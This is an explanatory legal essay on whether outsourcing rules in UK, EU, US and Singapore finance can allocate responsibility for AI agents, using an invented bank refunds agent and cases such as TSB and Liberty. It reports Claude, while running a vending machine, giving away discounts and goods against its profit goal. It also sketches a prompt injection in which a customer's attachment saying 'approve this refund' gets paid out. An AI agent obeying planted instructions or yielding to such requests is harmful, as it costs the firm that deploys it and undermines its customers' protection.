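# Can outsourcing law allocate responsibility for the actions of AI agents?

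## What are outsourcing rules, and who stands behind an AI agent?

Outsourcing is an arrangement in which a supplier performs a function that a firm would otherwise perform itself. A bank, for example, can employ people to read, investigate and answer its customers' complaints, or it can pay another company to do that work in the bank's name. If it pays another company, outsourcing rules govern the arrangement. According to *Key themes of resiliency, outsourcing and third-party risk management regimes*, by the lawyers Pierides and Mulligan, financial regulators commonly expect the firm to look into the supplier before signing, put certain terms in the contract, monitor the work and have a plan for taking it back. These expectations rest on the principle that the bank stays responsible for the handling of complaints, whoever answers them.

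The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers, and its rulebook has a chapter on complaints. Under the FCA's *DISP 1.1 Purpose and application*, a firm may use an outside administrator to handle complaints, resolve them, or both, but the firm's own obligations don't change. When a firm outsources activities to what the FCA calls a third party processor, the firm is responsible for the processor's acts and omissions, and the complaints rules apply to the firm rather than to the processor in that role.

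Under the FCA's *Outsourcing and operational resilience*, a guidance page for firms, cleaning, vending machines and standard off-the-shelf software do not count as outsourcing. Whether an AI agent counts is a separate question. International standards have been moving away from the term. Banks use suppliers to get specialist skills, cut costs and concentrate on their core business, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025), but digital technology has also made them depend on suppliers for services they never performed themselves. The committee, which sets international standards for supervising banks, therefore replaced a 2005 paper on outsourcing with principles that cover any formal arrangement under which a supplier provides a service to a bank, whether or not it is outsourcing.

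Finance has the most developed rules. Pierides and Mulligan find much the same expectations in the EU, the UK and the US, with recent updates in Singapore, Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands. But other sectors have rules of the same kind:

- In medicines manufacturing, the EU's *Article 12 Outsourced operations* requires a written contract for outsourced work and forbids the contractor to subcontract without written authorisation.
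- In aviation, the CAA's *ORO.GEN.205 Contracted activities*, from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, requires an operator to ensure that the services it buys comply with the applicable requirements. A contractor with no certificate of its own works under the operator's approval.
- In gambling, the Gambling Commission makes licensees responsible for the actions of third parties that provide any part of the licensed business. A breach puts the licence at risk.

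### What "responsible" can mean

A firm that is "responsible" for outsourced work may owe an explanation to a regulator, money to a customer, or both, and it may or may not be able to pass the cost on. Two British cases show how one of these can arise without the others.

Between 2010 and 2015, the insurer Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe sold mobile phone insurance in the UK through another company, which handled all the claims and complaints. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018), about 6,000 customers unfairly lost cover for theft or loss because they had not installed a particular phone-locating app. The supplier also relied too heavily on voice-analysis software to detect fraud, so it never adequately investigated some customers' claims. The FCA accepted that Liberty was free to outsource the work, but fined it £5,280,800 for failing to oversee the work properly, and stated in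 announcing the fine that Liberty had "retained regulatory responsibility" throughout. The supplier, with Liberty, had started a redress exercise that offered customers £3,963,540, of which they took up about £3.1 million.

The fine is an example of regulatory responsibility, which means answering to a regulator for a breach. Civil liability means owing compensation to the person harmed. The payments to Liberty's customers served as compensation, but redress is a broader term than civil liability because a firm may offer it voluntarily, as happened here. Who finally bears the cost of the fine and the redress depends on recourse, the firm's ability to recover its loss from a supplier.

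Recourse is easier to see in the case of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers' data to a new computer platform in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but the platform immediately failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. The Bank of England announced that its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA, which both supervise banks, had fined TSB a combined £48.65 million, partly for managing its outsourcing risks poorly. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress. TSB (2019) put its costs and lost income after the move at £330.2 million for 2018, partly offset by a provisional recovery of £153.0 million from Sabis, its IT provider.

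That is a little under half. The compensation came from TSB's own parent company, the Spanish bank Sabadell (Withers, 2019), and the new platform was Sabadell's in-house system. A payment within one corporate group is weak evidence of what a bank could recover from an independent supplier. A firm can easily pay a fine and compensate every customer without recovering any of the money.

### What makes an AI system an agent

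An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and acting on other systems, without a person approving each step. Its abilities usually come from a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that other companies build products on.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish "goal autonomy" from "solution autonomy". Goal autonomy is the power to decide what the system should achieve, and only the human user has it. Solution autonomy is the power to decide how to achieve it, which the user grants to the agent. Conventional refund software has no solution autonomy. It only follows rules written by a programmer, such as returning the second payment if a shop charges the same card the same amount twice within a minute. An agent might be told only to settle valid refund requests. It then decides which records to read,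 whether to ask the customer for a receipt and when it has enough information to pay. It may change its plan as it works, use other software tools or bring in other AI systems.

An AI agent's power to act matters as much as its power to plan. If an AI system only recommends a refund and an employee makes the decision, Reed and colleagues see no change in regulatory responsibility. They add that the employee may start approving whatever the system recommends, and that the firm must prevent this through training and procedures. An agent can issue the refund without an employee deciding to approve it.

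Setting goals and choosing means overlap. An agent told to "settle valid refund requests" has to decide what counts as valid in unclear cases, so it sets part of the goal. The user can also limit the agent's choice of means, for instance by capping what it may pay out. The distinction still captures what is new for users, who know what they asked for but don't know in advance what the agent will do about it.

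*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude an office vending machine to run in 2025, with instructions to stock it, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for the speciality drinks that employees wanted. It also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. Anthropic had set the goal of making a profit, but Claude chose to give the discounts. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, yet at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. These were 2025 models, so the losses are poor evidence of how well agents perform now, but any agent still chooses the means to a goal that someone else sets.

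### The companies behind a refunds agent

In an invented example, a bank uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. When a customer reports that a shop has charged her twice, the agent reads her message, checks her account and decides whether to refund her. If it decides to, it instructs a payments tool to make the transfer. The bank bought the agent from an agent vendor, a company that turns a foundation model into an agent and sells it. The model belongs to a model provider, the company that trained it and offers it to others. The whole system runs on a cloud host's computers. The bank pays the vendor £600,000 a year, of which the vendor pays £120,000 to the model provider.

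The bank is the deploying firm, meaning the organisation that puts the agent to work in its own business. (The names vary confusingly in the literature. Reed and colleagues call the vendor the "deployer" and the bank the "user", while the EU's AI Act calls the bank the "deployer".) At the end of the chain stands the affected person, here the customer, who experiences what the agent does without having had any part in producing it. Knowledge and control typically divide among them like this:

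| Party | Typically knows | Typically controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How it trained the model, and the weaknesses its tests found | The model's training, updates and withdrawal |
| Cloud host | Capacity, outages and access to its machines | Whether the computers stay available |
| Agent vendor | How the agent combines the model with instructions and tools | The agent's design and, often, the choice of model |
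| Deploying firm (the bank) | Its customers, its refund policy and its legal duties | The goal, the agent's access to accounts, and whether to use it at all |
| Affected person (the customer) | Her own transaction and the answer she received | Very little |

No party in the table has full information about the system. Reed and colleagues explain why a deploying firm may not know about a risk further up the supply chain. The supplier may know about the risk but keep it confidential for commercial reasons, or may not know that it has created one. The risk may also not exist until somebody combines the parts. In the refunds case, suppose that the model tends to follow instructions wherever they appear in a text, that the vendor's agent reads every attachment a customer sends, and that the payments tool carries out any instruction from the agent. Each part might be tolerable alone, but together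 they let a customer get paid by attaching a document that contains the words "approve this refund".

More disclosure would help with the first of these problems but do little for the last. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone has built the model into an agent with particular tools and deployed it in a particular setting. The vendor and the bank are closer to that setting, but they cannot fix some defects. For instance, the model provider can stop a model from reproducing sensitive data from its training more reliably than vendors can by each building their own safeguard.

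Outsourcing already involved long supply chains before AI agents. Sabis relied on 85 suppliers to deliver and run TSB's platform, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Bank supervisors already use the term "nth party" for a company further along a supplier's chain. The model provider in the refunds case is an nth party because it deals with the vendor, which in turn deals with the bank. The agent adds a new uncertainty, because no company in the chain, however diligent, has decided in advance what steps the agent will take to handle a given customer's request.

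Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the full burden on any one party makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would still hold the bank, as the regulated firm, primarily responsible, but would have regulation recognise that the vendor and the model provider help create the risk. This remedy is open to doubt even if their description of the chain is right, because the bank, unlike its customer, chose to use the agent and could have done without it.

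Suppose the agent sends a large batch of refunds to the wrong accounts. The regulator will want an explanation, the customers will want their money, and the bank will want somebody else to share the cost. That cost may far exceed the fees involved. Redress on the scale offered to Liberty's customers would equal more than six years of the bank's total payments to the vendor, and 33 years of the vendor's payments to the model provider. Outsourcing law starts by holding the bank responsible for its suppliers' work. Can that rule still allocate responsibility sensibly when the agent chooses the steps, and when companies the bank may never have dealt with hold much of the knowledge and control needed to prevent a mistake?

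## Why does a firm stay responsible for work it outsources?

A firm stays responsible for outsourced work because it owed the duty before it hired the supplier, and its contract with the supplier cannot cancel a duty owed to somebody else. In the UK, *SYSC 8 Outsourcing*, a chapter of the financial regulator's (FCA) handbook, provides that a firm that outsources a critical or important function "remains fully responsible" for its regulatory obligations, which arise under other rules.

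The chapter contains two versions of the rule. SYSC 8.1.6-AR applies to "common platform firms", which are broadly banks, building societies and investment firms. It covers only obligations under UK law on markets in financial instruments, which mostly concerns investments. SYSC 8.1.6R applies to all other firms and covers every obligation under the regulatory system. A bank's responsibility for outsourced complaints therefore rests less on SYSC 8 than on the FCA's complaints rules and the Prudential Regulation Authority's separate outsourcing rules.

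A function counts as critical or important if its failure would materially impair the firm's compliance, its financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its business. For other functions, the FCA expects firms to take the same rules into account in proportion to the risk. Under both versions of the rule, senior managers may not delegate their responsibility, the firm's obligations to its clients must not change, and the outsourcing must not undermine or change the terms on which the regulator authorised the firm.

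EU law has a similar rule with a wider reach. Under Article 28 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a financial firm that buys information technology services stays fully responsible for complying with DORA and with financial services law, whether or not the service counts as outsourcing. Under European banking guidelines on outsourcing, firms also keep full accountability and cannot delegate responsibility to the service provider, according to *CEBS and EBA guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys.

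The American text is softer because it lacks the force of law, as the agencies that issued it point out. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), from the three main federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC), states that using third parties does not "diminish or remove" a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law, including consumer protection law. A bank that breaks a fair lending statute through a supplier has still broken the statute, and the guidance only advises banks on how to avoid that.

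In September 2026 the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed new guidance, and they will rescind the 2023 text once the new one is final. They have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated activities. But the proposal drops the special category of "critical activities" and defers more to a bank's own reasonable judgment of risk. It would also allow a bank to choose a supplier that refuses onsite visits or cannot share some of the information the bank asks for, if other factors make up for this, so a bank could know less about its supplier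 while remaining just as responsible for it.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, also holds that using suppliers should not diminish a bank's responsibility to its customers and supervisors. Some contracts provide for "shared responsibility". In cloud computing, for example, the host commonly secures the machines and the customer secures what it runs on them. The committee accepts dividing the work this way, but holds the bank's board ultimately responsible for overseeing the risk.

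### The reasons for the rule

One reason is that a regulator authorises a bank only after examining its finances, managers and controls. If the bank could pass its duties to a contractor along with the work, a company the regulator had not examined would be running part of a regulated business, and the regulator might have no power over it. This explains why the FCA forbids outsourcing that would materially impair its ability to monitor the firm or undermine the conditions of the firm's authorisation.

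Another reason is that customers chose the bank. The woman whom a shop charged twice may have picked her bank for its reputation, but she has no say in who handles its refunds and may not know that the supplier exists. If responsibility moved with the work, a solvent and well-supervised bank could leave her with a claim against a weaker company without asking her.

The bank, on the other hand, can select the supplier, watch it and replace it. SYSC 8.1.8R turns this into a list of duties. Among other things, a common platform firm must:

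- check that the supplier has the ability and capacity to do the work, and any authorisation the law requires;
- set up methods for assessing the supplier's performance, and keep reviewing it;
- keep enough expertise of its own to supervise the work;
- act if the supplier appears to be failing;
- be able to end the arrangement, immediately if clients' interests require it, without harming the service;
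- keep the work going afterwards, by moving it to another supplier or doing it itself.

The bank's licence and the customer's lack of choice would justify the rule even if the bank knew nothing about what its supplier was doing. The argument that the bank can select, watch and replace its supplier may hold in one market but not in another. Where the bank can't do these things, the customer still knows whom to complain to, but the rule does less to prevent further mistakes.

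### Private law starts from the opposite rule

In English law, someone who hires an independent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's negligence, because people are generally liable only for their own carelessness. The main exception is vicarious liability, which makes one person, typically an employer, liable for another's wrong, but it does not cover true independent contractors. If a householder carefully chooses a removal company and its driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist must therefore claim against the driver or the company.

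A second route to liability is the non-delegable duty, whose holder remains liable if an independent contractor performs it carelessly. The leading English authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000, a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a class swimming lesson at a public pool in Basildon and suffered a serious brain injury. The lesson was part of the curriculum and took place in school hours. The council was responsible for her school, but it did not employ the swimming teacher or the lifeguard, who were supplied by a contractor trading as Direct Swimming Services.

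She alleged that the teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent and that the council was liable for it. Two lower courts threw out the claim that the council owed her a non-delegable duty. The Supreme Court unanimously restored it and sent the case back to the High Court to establish the facts, so its judgment contains no finding that anyone was careless. Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, set aside an older group of cases about highways and hazardous work and identified five features in the rest:

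1. The claimant is a patient, a child or somebody else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. A relationship that existed before the accident places the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and gives the defendant a positive duty to protect her.
3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty, whether personally, through employees or through others.
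4. The defendant has delegated to a third party a function that is an integral part of the duty, along with the custody or care that goes with it.
5. The third party was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some side matter.

Lord Sumption wanted to stop the exception "from eating up the rule". A school that undertakes to teach swimming is liable for a swimming instructor's carelessness, but it is not normally liable for the carelessness of a zoo that the class visits, because it has not given the zoo any control over the children. The duty also does not apply where the defendant only had to arrange a service. He agreed with an older decision that an education authority was not liable for a taxi firm's negligence, because the authority's duty was to arrange and pay for the transport, not to drive the children itself.

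The court's reasons resemble the case for the outsourcing rule. Parents generally know nothing about a school's contractors and cannot influence which ones it chooses, and only the school can make sure they are competent. Lord Sumption added that until fairly recently schools used their own staff for most of this work and were vicariously liable for them, so holding a school liable for its contractors restores protection that pupils would otherwise lose through outsourcing.

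Lady Hale made the same argument with three imaginary pupils, all injured by careless supervision in a swimming lesson. The first attends an expensive private school, which owes her a contractual duty of care. The second attends a state school whose council employs the instructor and is vicariously liable for him. The third attends a state school that has hired a contractor. Lady Hale thought the public would be perplexed if the third pupil were the only one who could not sue her school. In 1956, the legal scholar Glanville Williams had objected that contractors are often richer than the people who hire them and should carry the liability alone. Lady Hale thought this scarcely applies today, when large organisations may outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. Williams's objection is somewhat more persuasive when the supplier, or the supplier's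 supplier, is one of the largest technology companies.

The test would probably not protect a bank's customer in an ordinary case, because an adult with a current account is not in the bank's custody or care. Her contract may protect her just as well, though. Lord Sumption noted that a party that contracts to do work carefully will normally be taken to promise that whoever does the work will do it carefully. People who have no contract with the bank lack this protection. If the bank's supplier carelessly flags a stranger's account as fraudulent and another bank freezes it, the stranger would usually have to sue the supplier or prove that the bank that hired it was itself negligent.

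American law has a similar structure with looser boundaries. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of US case law, states the rule that a client is not liable for a contractor's negligence and then lists many exceptions. Some concern the client's own negligence, such as in choosing the contractor, and others impose non-delegable duties.

One of these exceptions concerns the maintenance of a machine. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed and her car struck another. A garage had overhauled the brakes badly about three months earlier, and the driver had no reason to suspect a fault. The California Supreme Court still held her liable, because the duty to keep a car's brakes in order was non-delegable. The other motorist was neither a child nor in the driver's care, so the motorist would have had difficulty meeting the *Woodland*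 test. The California court based the duty on the danger of putting a car with bad brakes on the road.

The outsourcing rule goes further than either doctrine. In *Woodland* and in *Maloney*, the client is liable for a contractor's negligence, so the claimant must still show that somebody was negligent. A firm may breach a regulatory obligation even if nobody was negligent. If a rule requires a bank to pay a refund by a certain date, the bank breaks the rule by paying late, however careful its contractor was.

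Both doctrines allow the client to recover the damages it pays. In cases from the 1880s that the UK Supreme Court relied on, Lord Blackburn explained that a person with such a duty may hire someone else to perform it and take an indemnity (a promise to cover the loss if the work goes wrong), but remains liable to the injured person. The victim can therefore still sue the client, even if the indemnity shifts the final cost to someone else.

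### What regulators have punished

In the published cases, regulators have fined firms for overseeing their suppliers poorly, not simply because a supplier failed, even though the firms are "fully responsible" for the outsourced work. Liberty's £5.3 million fine was for poor oversight of the company that handled its phone insurance claims. The best-known British case since then, TSB's failed migration of 2018, follows the same pattern.

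The FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million. Sabis, the supplier, had built and run the platform that failed. The regulators penalised TSB for its own failure to organise and control the migration adequately and to properly manage the risks of outsourcing to Sabis.

TSB and Sabis belonged to the same group, but sharing a parent did not by itself give TSB control over Sabis. When a common platform firm uses a supplier in its own group, the FCA lets it take into account how far it controls or can influence that supplier. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision now advises banks not to treat suppliers in their own group as inherently less risky.

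In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer during the migration, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised the outsourcing properly. In particular, TSB had not adequately reassessed Sabis's ability to do the work as the project went on, and had not obtained enough assurance that Sabis was ready to run the platform.

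His fine came under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named individuals accountable for parts of a financial firm's business. Pierides and Mulligan explain that a firm must give one of its senior managers responsibility for its regulatory obligations on outsourcing. The law firm Blake Morgan adds in *FCA third party arrangements responsibility and oversight is under increasing scrutiny* that the FCA wants managers to show they acted before problems arose, not just afterwards.

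A senior manager who took reasonable steps has a good defence even if the supplier failed badly, but the firm must still put things right for its customers, as TSB did by paying redress on top of its fine. The regime gives a particular person a reason to ask the supplier difficult questions before the launch, and it prevents the firm's responsibility from being spread across committees until nobody is accountable. This is fair only if that person was able to get useful answers.

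In a smaller case, a card processor's systems failed for more than eight hours on 24 December 2015, and 3,367 customers of the British bank Raphaels could not use their prepaid and charge cards. The two UK regulators fined Raphaels about £1.9 million in 2019. Pierides and Mulligan describe the bank's fault as deficient business continuity and disaster recovery procedures, because it had not properly established how its processors would keep the cards working in an emergency. They also cite an Irish fine of more than €10 million on a fund administrator. The central bank criticised the administrator's record keeping and its failure to check fund valuations before releasing them.

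So regulators fined these firms for poor oversight, although the supplier's failure caused the harm and usually prompted the investigation. This is partly because a regulator with limited staff will prefer cases where the firm was plainly at fault. Under the wording of SYSC 8, a firm that chose its supplier well, watched it closely and still saw it fail would be responsible for any resulting breach, but these fines are poor evidence of how severely a regulator would treat the firm.

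### Five conditions for the rule to work

The rules, the cases and the reasons behind them suggest five conditions that the outsourcing rule needs to work. The conditions are an inference from this material, since no regulator or court sets them out as a list, and some have firmer support than others.

1. A firm owes the duty. Every version of the rule begins with a licensed firm that already has obligations, just as the duty in *Woodland* began with the school's relationship to its pupil. Without such a firm, there is no responsibility for the rule to preserve.

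2. The firm knows enough about the supplier's work. Under SYSC 8.1.8R it must assess and review the work, and the supplier must disclose any development that could seriously affect its ability to perform. More generally, Reed and colleagues observe that regulation assumes that the people in a regulated firm know the risks their activity creates and can control them.

3. The firm has control over the work. Under SYSC 8.1.9R, a common platform firm must have a written agreement that preserves its right to give the supplier instructions. The agreement must also let the supplier outsource further only with the firm's written consent.

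4. The firm has recourse against the supplier. This is the condition with the least support in the rules. SYSC 8 requires the contract to allocate rights and obligations clearly but does not require an indemnity. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision includes indemnities, and limits on the supplier's liability, among the terms that a bank's contract should consider.

5. The firm has a practical way to replace the supplier. The right to terminate is of little use on its own, so the rules also require the firm to keep the service going by moving the work elsewhere or taking it back.

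A contractor that employs people to handle complaints can meet all five. The bank owes the duty to its customers. It can listen to calls and read a sample of letters, change the instructions when it finds a mistake, claim its losses under the contract, and eventually replace the contractor with another company or its own staff. A fine for bad complaint handling is then useful because the bank has both a reason and the means to improve the work.

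In ordinary outsourcing, firms often fall short of this duty to know about their suppliers' work. Pierides and Mulligan cite figures that the European Central Bank published in 2024 on the outsourcing contracts of 109 institutions. The institutions reported that more than 10% of their contracts for critical functions did not comply with existing regulatory expectations. Over the previous three years, 20% of the non-compliant contracts had no proper risk assessment and 60% had no audit. Because the institutions reported on themselves, these figures may well understate the problem.

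Sometimes the obstacle is the supplier's market power. Pierides and Mulligan note that dominant providers can typically limit the audit rights they grant. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports a similar worry among American regulators about core service providers, the companies that run basic account systems for many smaller banks. The regulators say these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on them. The OCC had already asked community banks about their difficulties with such suppliers in *Bulletin 2025-39* (2025), including difficulties with contract negotiations, oversight and "core conversions", meaning moves from one core system to another. A small bank may have the right to leave its supplier but find the conversion too difficult.

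The five conditions are not legal defences, so a bank that cannot see into its supplier's systems, or has signed away its right to compensation, is just as responsible. In *Woodland*, Lord Sumption held that where a non-delegable duty exists, a defendant can be liable without having control over the place where the injury happens. Liability depended on the school's authority over the child, and the school did not need any control over the pool or the lifeguard.

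There is a serious argument that only the first condition matters. The firm chose to outsource. If it could not understand, control or replace the supplier, or recover its losses from it, the firm could have kept the work in house or not offered the service. Strict responsibility would push it towards one of those options, and meanwhile customers would have someone solvent to pay them. The argument is strong for compensation, because a customer's loss is the same whether or not her bank could have prevented it.

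This argument does less to explain how to prevent harm. A bank that can only accept or refuse a supplier has crude control, which it exercises once, before it knows how the work will turn out. It loses even that control if every supplier offers the same terms, or if it can no longer do the work itself. Pierides and Mulligan warn that most outsourcing involves some loss of operational control, data and expertise. A bank that closed its complaints department five years ago can't quickly reopen it, even if it is fined again, because the staff who knew how to run it have left.

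## Does using an AI agent count as outsourcing?

The bank must handle refunds properly whether or not using its AI agent counts as outsourcing, because that duty comes from other rules. The classification determines which precautions the bank must take. If it has outsourced its refunds, it needs a written agreement with certain terms, a way to monitor the supplier and a plan for doing without the supplier. If it has only bought software, the outsourcing rules require none of these, but the bank is still responsible for the refunds, even if its contract lacks those terms.

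### The definition of outsourcing

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Third Party Risk Management* (2025) also uses the short definition of outsourcing, which condenses one in EU investment law and the UK rules derived from it. The full definition covers any arrangement in which a service provider performs a process, service or activity that the firm would otherwise undertake itself. In 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which issues guidelines to banks and their national supervisors, added that firms should consider whether the supplier performs the function on a recurrent or ongoing basis, and whether firms could realistically perform it themselves, even if the firm in question never has.

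So a service provider must perform a function on a continuing basis, and the function must be work that the firm would otherwise do. A contractor that employs people to answer complaints easily meets this definition.

Using software usually hasn't counted as outsourcing, because the supplier of a program does not perform the work. When a bank clerk calculates interest in a spreadsheet, the clerk performs the calculation, not the spreadsheet's publisher. This fits the FCA's view that standard off-the-shelf software is not outsourcing. A 2021 supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority lists off-the-shelf machine learning models and open source software among the purchases that may fall outside the definition of outsourcing.

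A machine learning model of that period typically gave the bank a score or a forecast, and the bank's staff or systems acted on it. The refunds agent makes the payment itself. Software is not a legal person, so either the vendor performs the function through its agent or the bank performs it with a tool it has bought, and the definition does not settle which.

It is also unclear whether the bank would otherwise do the work, because that depends on how one describes it. The refunds agent can accurately be described as "handling refund requests", which the bank's employees used to do, or as "running a large language model", which few banks would do for themselves. The first description seems better here, because the rules exist partly to protect the customer waiting for her money, and her bank has stopped handling refund requests itself. A vendor that wants to avoid onerous contract terms will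 prefer the second.

Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI changes supplier due diligence for financial services firms, say experts* summarises a 2026 report in which the law firm argues that agents blur the traditional boundary between licensing technology and outsourcing a business process. Yvonne Dunn, one of the report's main authors, contrasts a passive tool that produces a summary with an agent that could categorise a risk, trigger a background check, or write to another company. She thinks the critical question for a financial firm is how much autonomy the agent has, not necessarily how it works.

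Dunn was discussing what a firm should ask its suppliers. If autonomy also decided whether an arrangement is outsourcing, a software purchase could arguably become outsourcing without any change to the vendor, the contract or the software. Suppose a bank's employees approve every refund that the agent proposes, and the bank then switches the approval step off. Reclassifying the arrangement would be awkward but reasonable, since the bank has handed over more of the work. A bank therefore couldn't classify an agent only once, when it signs the contract.

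How a supplier charges is becoming a less useful clue to whether its service counts as outsourcing. Mottau and McNamara, in *AI agents*, an article for the Australian law firm Allens, explain that under most outsourcing contracts the customer pays for the supplier's staff plus a margin. This works badly once agents replace the staff, and they see a growing desire for contracts in which supplier and customer share the gains. Companies that used to sell hours of labour and companies that used to sell software may end up selling much the same thing.

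### Rules that reach beyond outsourcing

For technology, the EU's DORA avoids most of this difficulty because it applies whether or not the firm would otherwise do the work itself. It covers information and communication technology (ICT) services, which are broadly digital and data services that a supplier provides through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. The official templates in which EU firms register their technology contracts include a category for software licences, which outsourcing rules have usually left out.

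For other services, the EBA has rewritten its 2019 outsourcing guidelines. The EBA's *Draft Guidelines on the sound management of third-party risk* (2025) treated outsourcing as a subset of third-party arrangements, meaning any business arrangement with an outside supplier. The EBA published the final version on 18 September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), the final version covers all third-party arrangements for non-ICT services, with exceptions such as statutory audits, market information, global payment networks and immaterial services.

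As of early October, the EBA had not specified when the new guidelines take effect, and the 2019 guidelines remain in force until they do. Morrison Foerster describes a two-year transition for existing arrangements that support critical or important functions. The older, narrower definition will therefore remain relevant for some time.

The EU now has one set of rules for ICT services and another for everything else, and an AI agent doesn't fit clearly into either. The EBA's draft guidelines gave customer services and administrative services as examples of non-ICT functions, according to Linklaters' *EBA to extend its outsourcing guidelines to cover all third party risks*. The refunds agent provides customer service by running software. One *Response to consultation on draft Guidelines* said that the boundary remained ambiguous and that firms might apply it inconsistently. PayTechLaw's *From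 Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements*, a commentary on the draft, called the separation practically unmanageable because modern services usually have digital parts, and said that the EBA's list of non-ICT services consisted almost entirely of hybrids.

The final text has not removed the problem. Morrison Foerster expects that firms will still have to assess whether the ICT element of a mixed service is enough to bring it under DORA, in addition to applying the guidelines. But a mistake may matter less than these complaints imply, because both regimes require a firm to investigate its supplier, obtain audit rights and plan its exit. DORA is binding legislation, while the guidelines are softer law that national supervisors must follow or explain why they don't. A bank that is unsure about its refunds agent would be prudent to meet DORA's requirements and also assess the agent as a customer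 service.

Singapore has proposed a simpler solution. On 6 March 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a consultation on third-party risk. Reed Smith's *MAS proposes enhanced risk management requirements for financial institutions* says the proposal would extend the outsourcing requirements to all third-party arrangements. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS proposes third party risk management guidelines* (2026) explains that the new guidelines would replace the separate outsourcing guidelines for banks and other financial institutions, and would apply to every financial institution that relies on third-party services. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Proposes New Third-Party Risk Management Guidelines to Cover All Third-Party Services* attributes the change to firms' use of suppliers moving beyond outsourcing. Under the proposal, a bank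 would gain little by arguing that its AI agent is only software and not outsourcing.

The American guidance of 2023 already covers any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, "by contract or otherwise". In the UK, the FCA's SYSC 8 still applies only to outsourcing, although the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to control the risks of other important third-party arrangements.

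The EBA draft applies its stricter requirements only to critical or important functions. As rules widen beyond outsourcing, a bank's obligations therefore depend more on how important the work is and less on whether it counts as outsourcing. An agent's work can become more important without a new contract. A trial in which it handles fifty refunds a week is hardly critical to a large bank, but if the bank later gives it every refund, a failure could put the bank in breach of its duties to thousands of customers.

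### Four ways to set up the refunds agent

Financial firms often get help with AI from outside. In a Capgemini survey of more than 1,000 respondents, two-thirds said that they work with external partners for AI expertise and cloud platforms, as Computer Weekly reported. But a bank can obtain a refunds agent in several ways:

- It can buy the agent as a service from a vendor.
- It can build the agent itself and connect it to a model provider's interface, so that the model runs on computers outside the bank.
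- It can build the agent on open weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, published for others to download, and run everything on its own machines.
- It can acquire an agent without meaning to, when a supplier that already handles its refunds starts using one.

(An agent that the customer herself uses is a different case, because the bank has not arranged for it to do anything.)

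The answers below are readings of the definitions, and a regulator could take a different view.

| Set-up | Is it outsourcing? | Is it an ICT service under DORA? | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent bought as a service | Probably, if it completes refunds without staff approval | Yes | Whether the vendor performs the work or only supplies a tool |
| Agent built in-house on a provider's interface | Probably not | Yes, for access to the model | Whether the function is handling refunds or running a model |
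| Agent built on open weights and run on the bank's machines | No | Probably not | Whether any company continues to provide a service |
| Agent added by an existing supplier | Yes, it already was | Possibly, as part of a mixed service | Whether the bank finds out, and whether using the model counts as subcontracting |

When the bank buys the agent as a service, the vendor hosts and updates it, and the bank's staff may see only the cases the agent refers to them. Solicitors Journal's *Contracting for AI in financial services outsourcing* observes that a financial firm whose supplier relies heavily on AI still buys an outcome, even though agents can now do work that teams of people used to do. If a bank's complaints contractor replaced its staff with agents, nobody would think the bank had stopped outsourcing, so it would be odd if buying the same result directly from an agent vendor fell outside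 the rules.

One could reasonably reply that the bank may be running its own refunds department with a rented tool, since it writes the refund policy, caps the payments and decides which accounts the agent can reach. This reply is more convincing when the product is standard and the bank's employees closely supervise it. It is least convincing when the vendor adapts the agent to the bank, monitors its performance and corrects its mistakes, because the vendor then does much of what a contractor's managers would do.

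An agent built in-house is harder to call outsourcing. The bank's engineers write its instructions and connect it to the payments tool. At each step, the agent sends text to the model provider's computers and receives a reply that determines what it does next. The bank is buying one input to the refund process, and the provider may not know what that input is used for. But choosing the next step is the part of the work that most needs judgment. Since a firm can outsource part of a function, a regulator could argue that the bank has outsourced the judgment and kept the rest.

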